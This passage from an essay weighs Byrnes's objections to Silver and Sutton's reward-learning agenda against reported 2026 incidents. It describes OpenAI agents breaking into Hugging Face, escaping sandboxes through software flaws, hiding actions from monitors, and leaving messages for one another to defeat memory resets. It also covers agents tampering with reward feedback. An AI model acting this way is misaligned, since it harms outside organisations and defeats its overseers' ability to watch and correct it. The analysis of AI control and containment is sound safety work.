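Byrnes replies that if the reward depends on feedback, an agent can raise it by forcing people to give good feedback. If it depends on signs of happiness, he says, the agent can alter the people. The paperclip example works only if the agent's measure of distress stays accurate even though the agent has reason to interfere with it. This is the same difficulty as in Cohen's camera thought experiment, with a person in place of the box.

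### Three safety benefits

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks, and that systems which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. Interpretability matters because developers can correct only what they notice. Silver and Sutton set three possible benefits against these risks.

An agent that keeps learning can adapt as the world changes, while a fixed system may become unsuited to it. A learning agent could adjust to a pandemic, work around broken hardware, or recognise that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it. But it could also use its skill at recognising distress to hide the behaviour that caused it. The ability to work around broken hardware also raises a safety problem, because a working off switch and a faulty power supply both interrupt an agent that cares only about its reward. The off-switch game was designed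 to show what it takes for an agent to distinguish between them.

Another benefit is that the reward can be adjusted. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when they see someone gaming the system or causing harm. The comparison is fair for errors that show up early and can be corrected. But it leaves out that people who set goals for each other usually have similar abilities and can rely on courts and colleagues when someone cheats.

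The last benefit is that physical experiments are slow, which they think may limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. This limit doesn't apply to work done entirely on computers, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered him there. Sutton's other statements suggest that they disagree about more than the reward function. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether AI systems that "don't even exist yet" were threatening anyone, or whether people were projecting their fear of outsiders onto them. Byrnes responded that Silver and Sutton's own paper reasons in detail about systems that don't yet exist. In September 2025 Sutton told a conference that the fear of AI was "exaggerated" and stoked by organisations and people who benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In 2023 he had argued that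 it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced agents autonomy one day, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. To someone who holds that view, eventually losing the ability to correct agents is less obviously a failure.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 after their agents reached outside systems, so developers have now gone through the process of correcting agents far more capable than AlphaZero's game-playing successors. OpenAI's case is better documented. The company missed early warnings of its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face and traced the break-in to them only after Hugging Face announced it.

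OpenAI set out its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company was concerned about the break-in and about early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking skill in OpenAI's safety rules. It planned to secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning, and do more research on alignment. Heath (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety.

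In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models, for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. These let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI repaired the faults, tightened its network, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

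The latest account, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (late October 2026), reports that OpenAI has barred internet access during training. A review after the July break-in has led OpenAI to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that its monitoring had missed a great deal. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified the fixes.

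OpenAI noticed the behaviour, stopped the training when it decided to, changed the environment and started again. This fits Silver and Sutton's view, but Byrnes also expects this kind of correction to work on present systems. Its success is about equally likely on either view, so it gives little evidence for one over the other.

The details somewhat favour Byrnes. OpenAI announced tighter security in August, but a model escaped again in September by another route. Most of the repairs reported since then are to the software around the agents, which is containment in Byrnes's sense. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but there may be routes that take more effort. OpenAI had told its agents to escape, so the exercise tested the containment, not whether agents would try to escape unprompted.

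A commenter on Byrnes's essay observed that developers can reset an AI system's memory, so that it never accumulates what it needs to defeat their defences. In July OpenAI's agents got round this by leaving messages for one another. Developers rely on this safeguard now, but it would disappear under Silver and Sutton's plan, because agents that learn continuously for months or years would keep such knowledge themselves.

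These agents had also learned from human text, so their conduct may be weak evidence of how a superlearner would behave. But developers could run a more revealing test on either kind of agent. After correcting an agent, they could leave a new, harmless gap in its sandbox without telling it, then give it a task that would be easier to complete by using the gap. If the agent found the gap and reported it, that would be better evidence that its aims had changed than good behavior in a sandbox with no gaps. Byrnes would still ask whether the agent had guessed that someone was watching.
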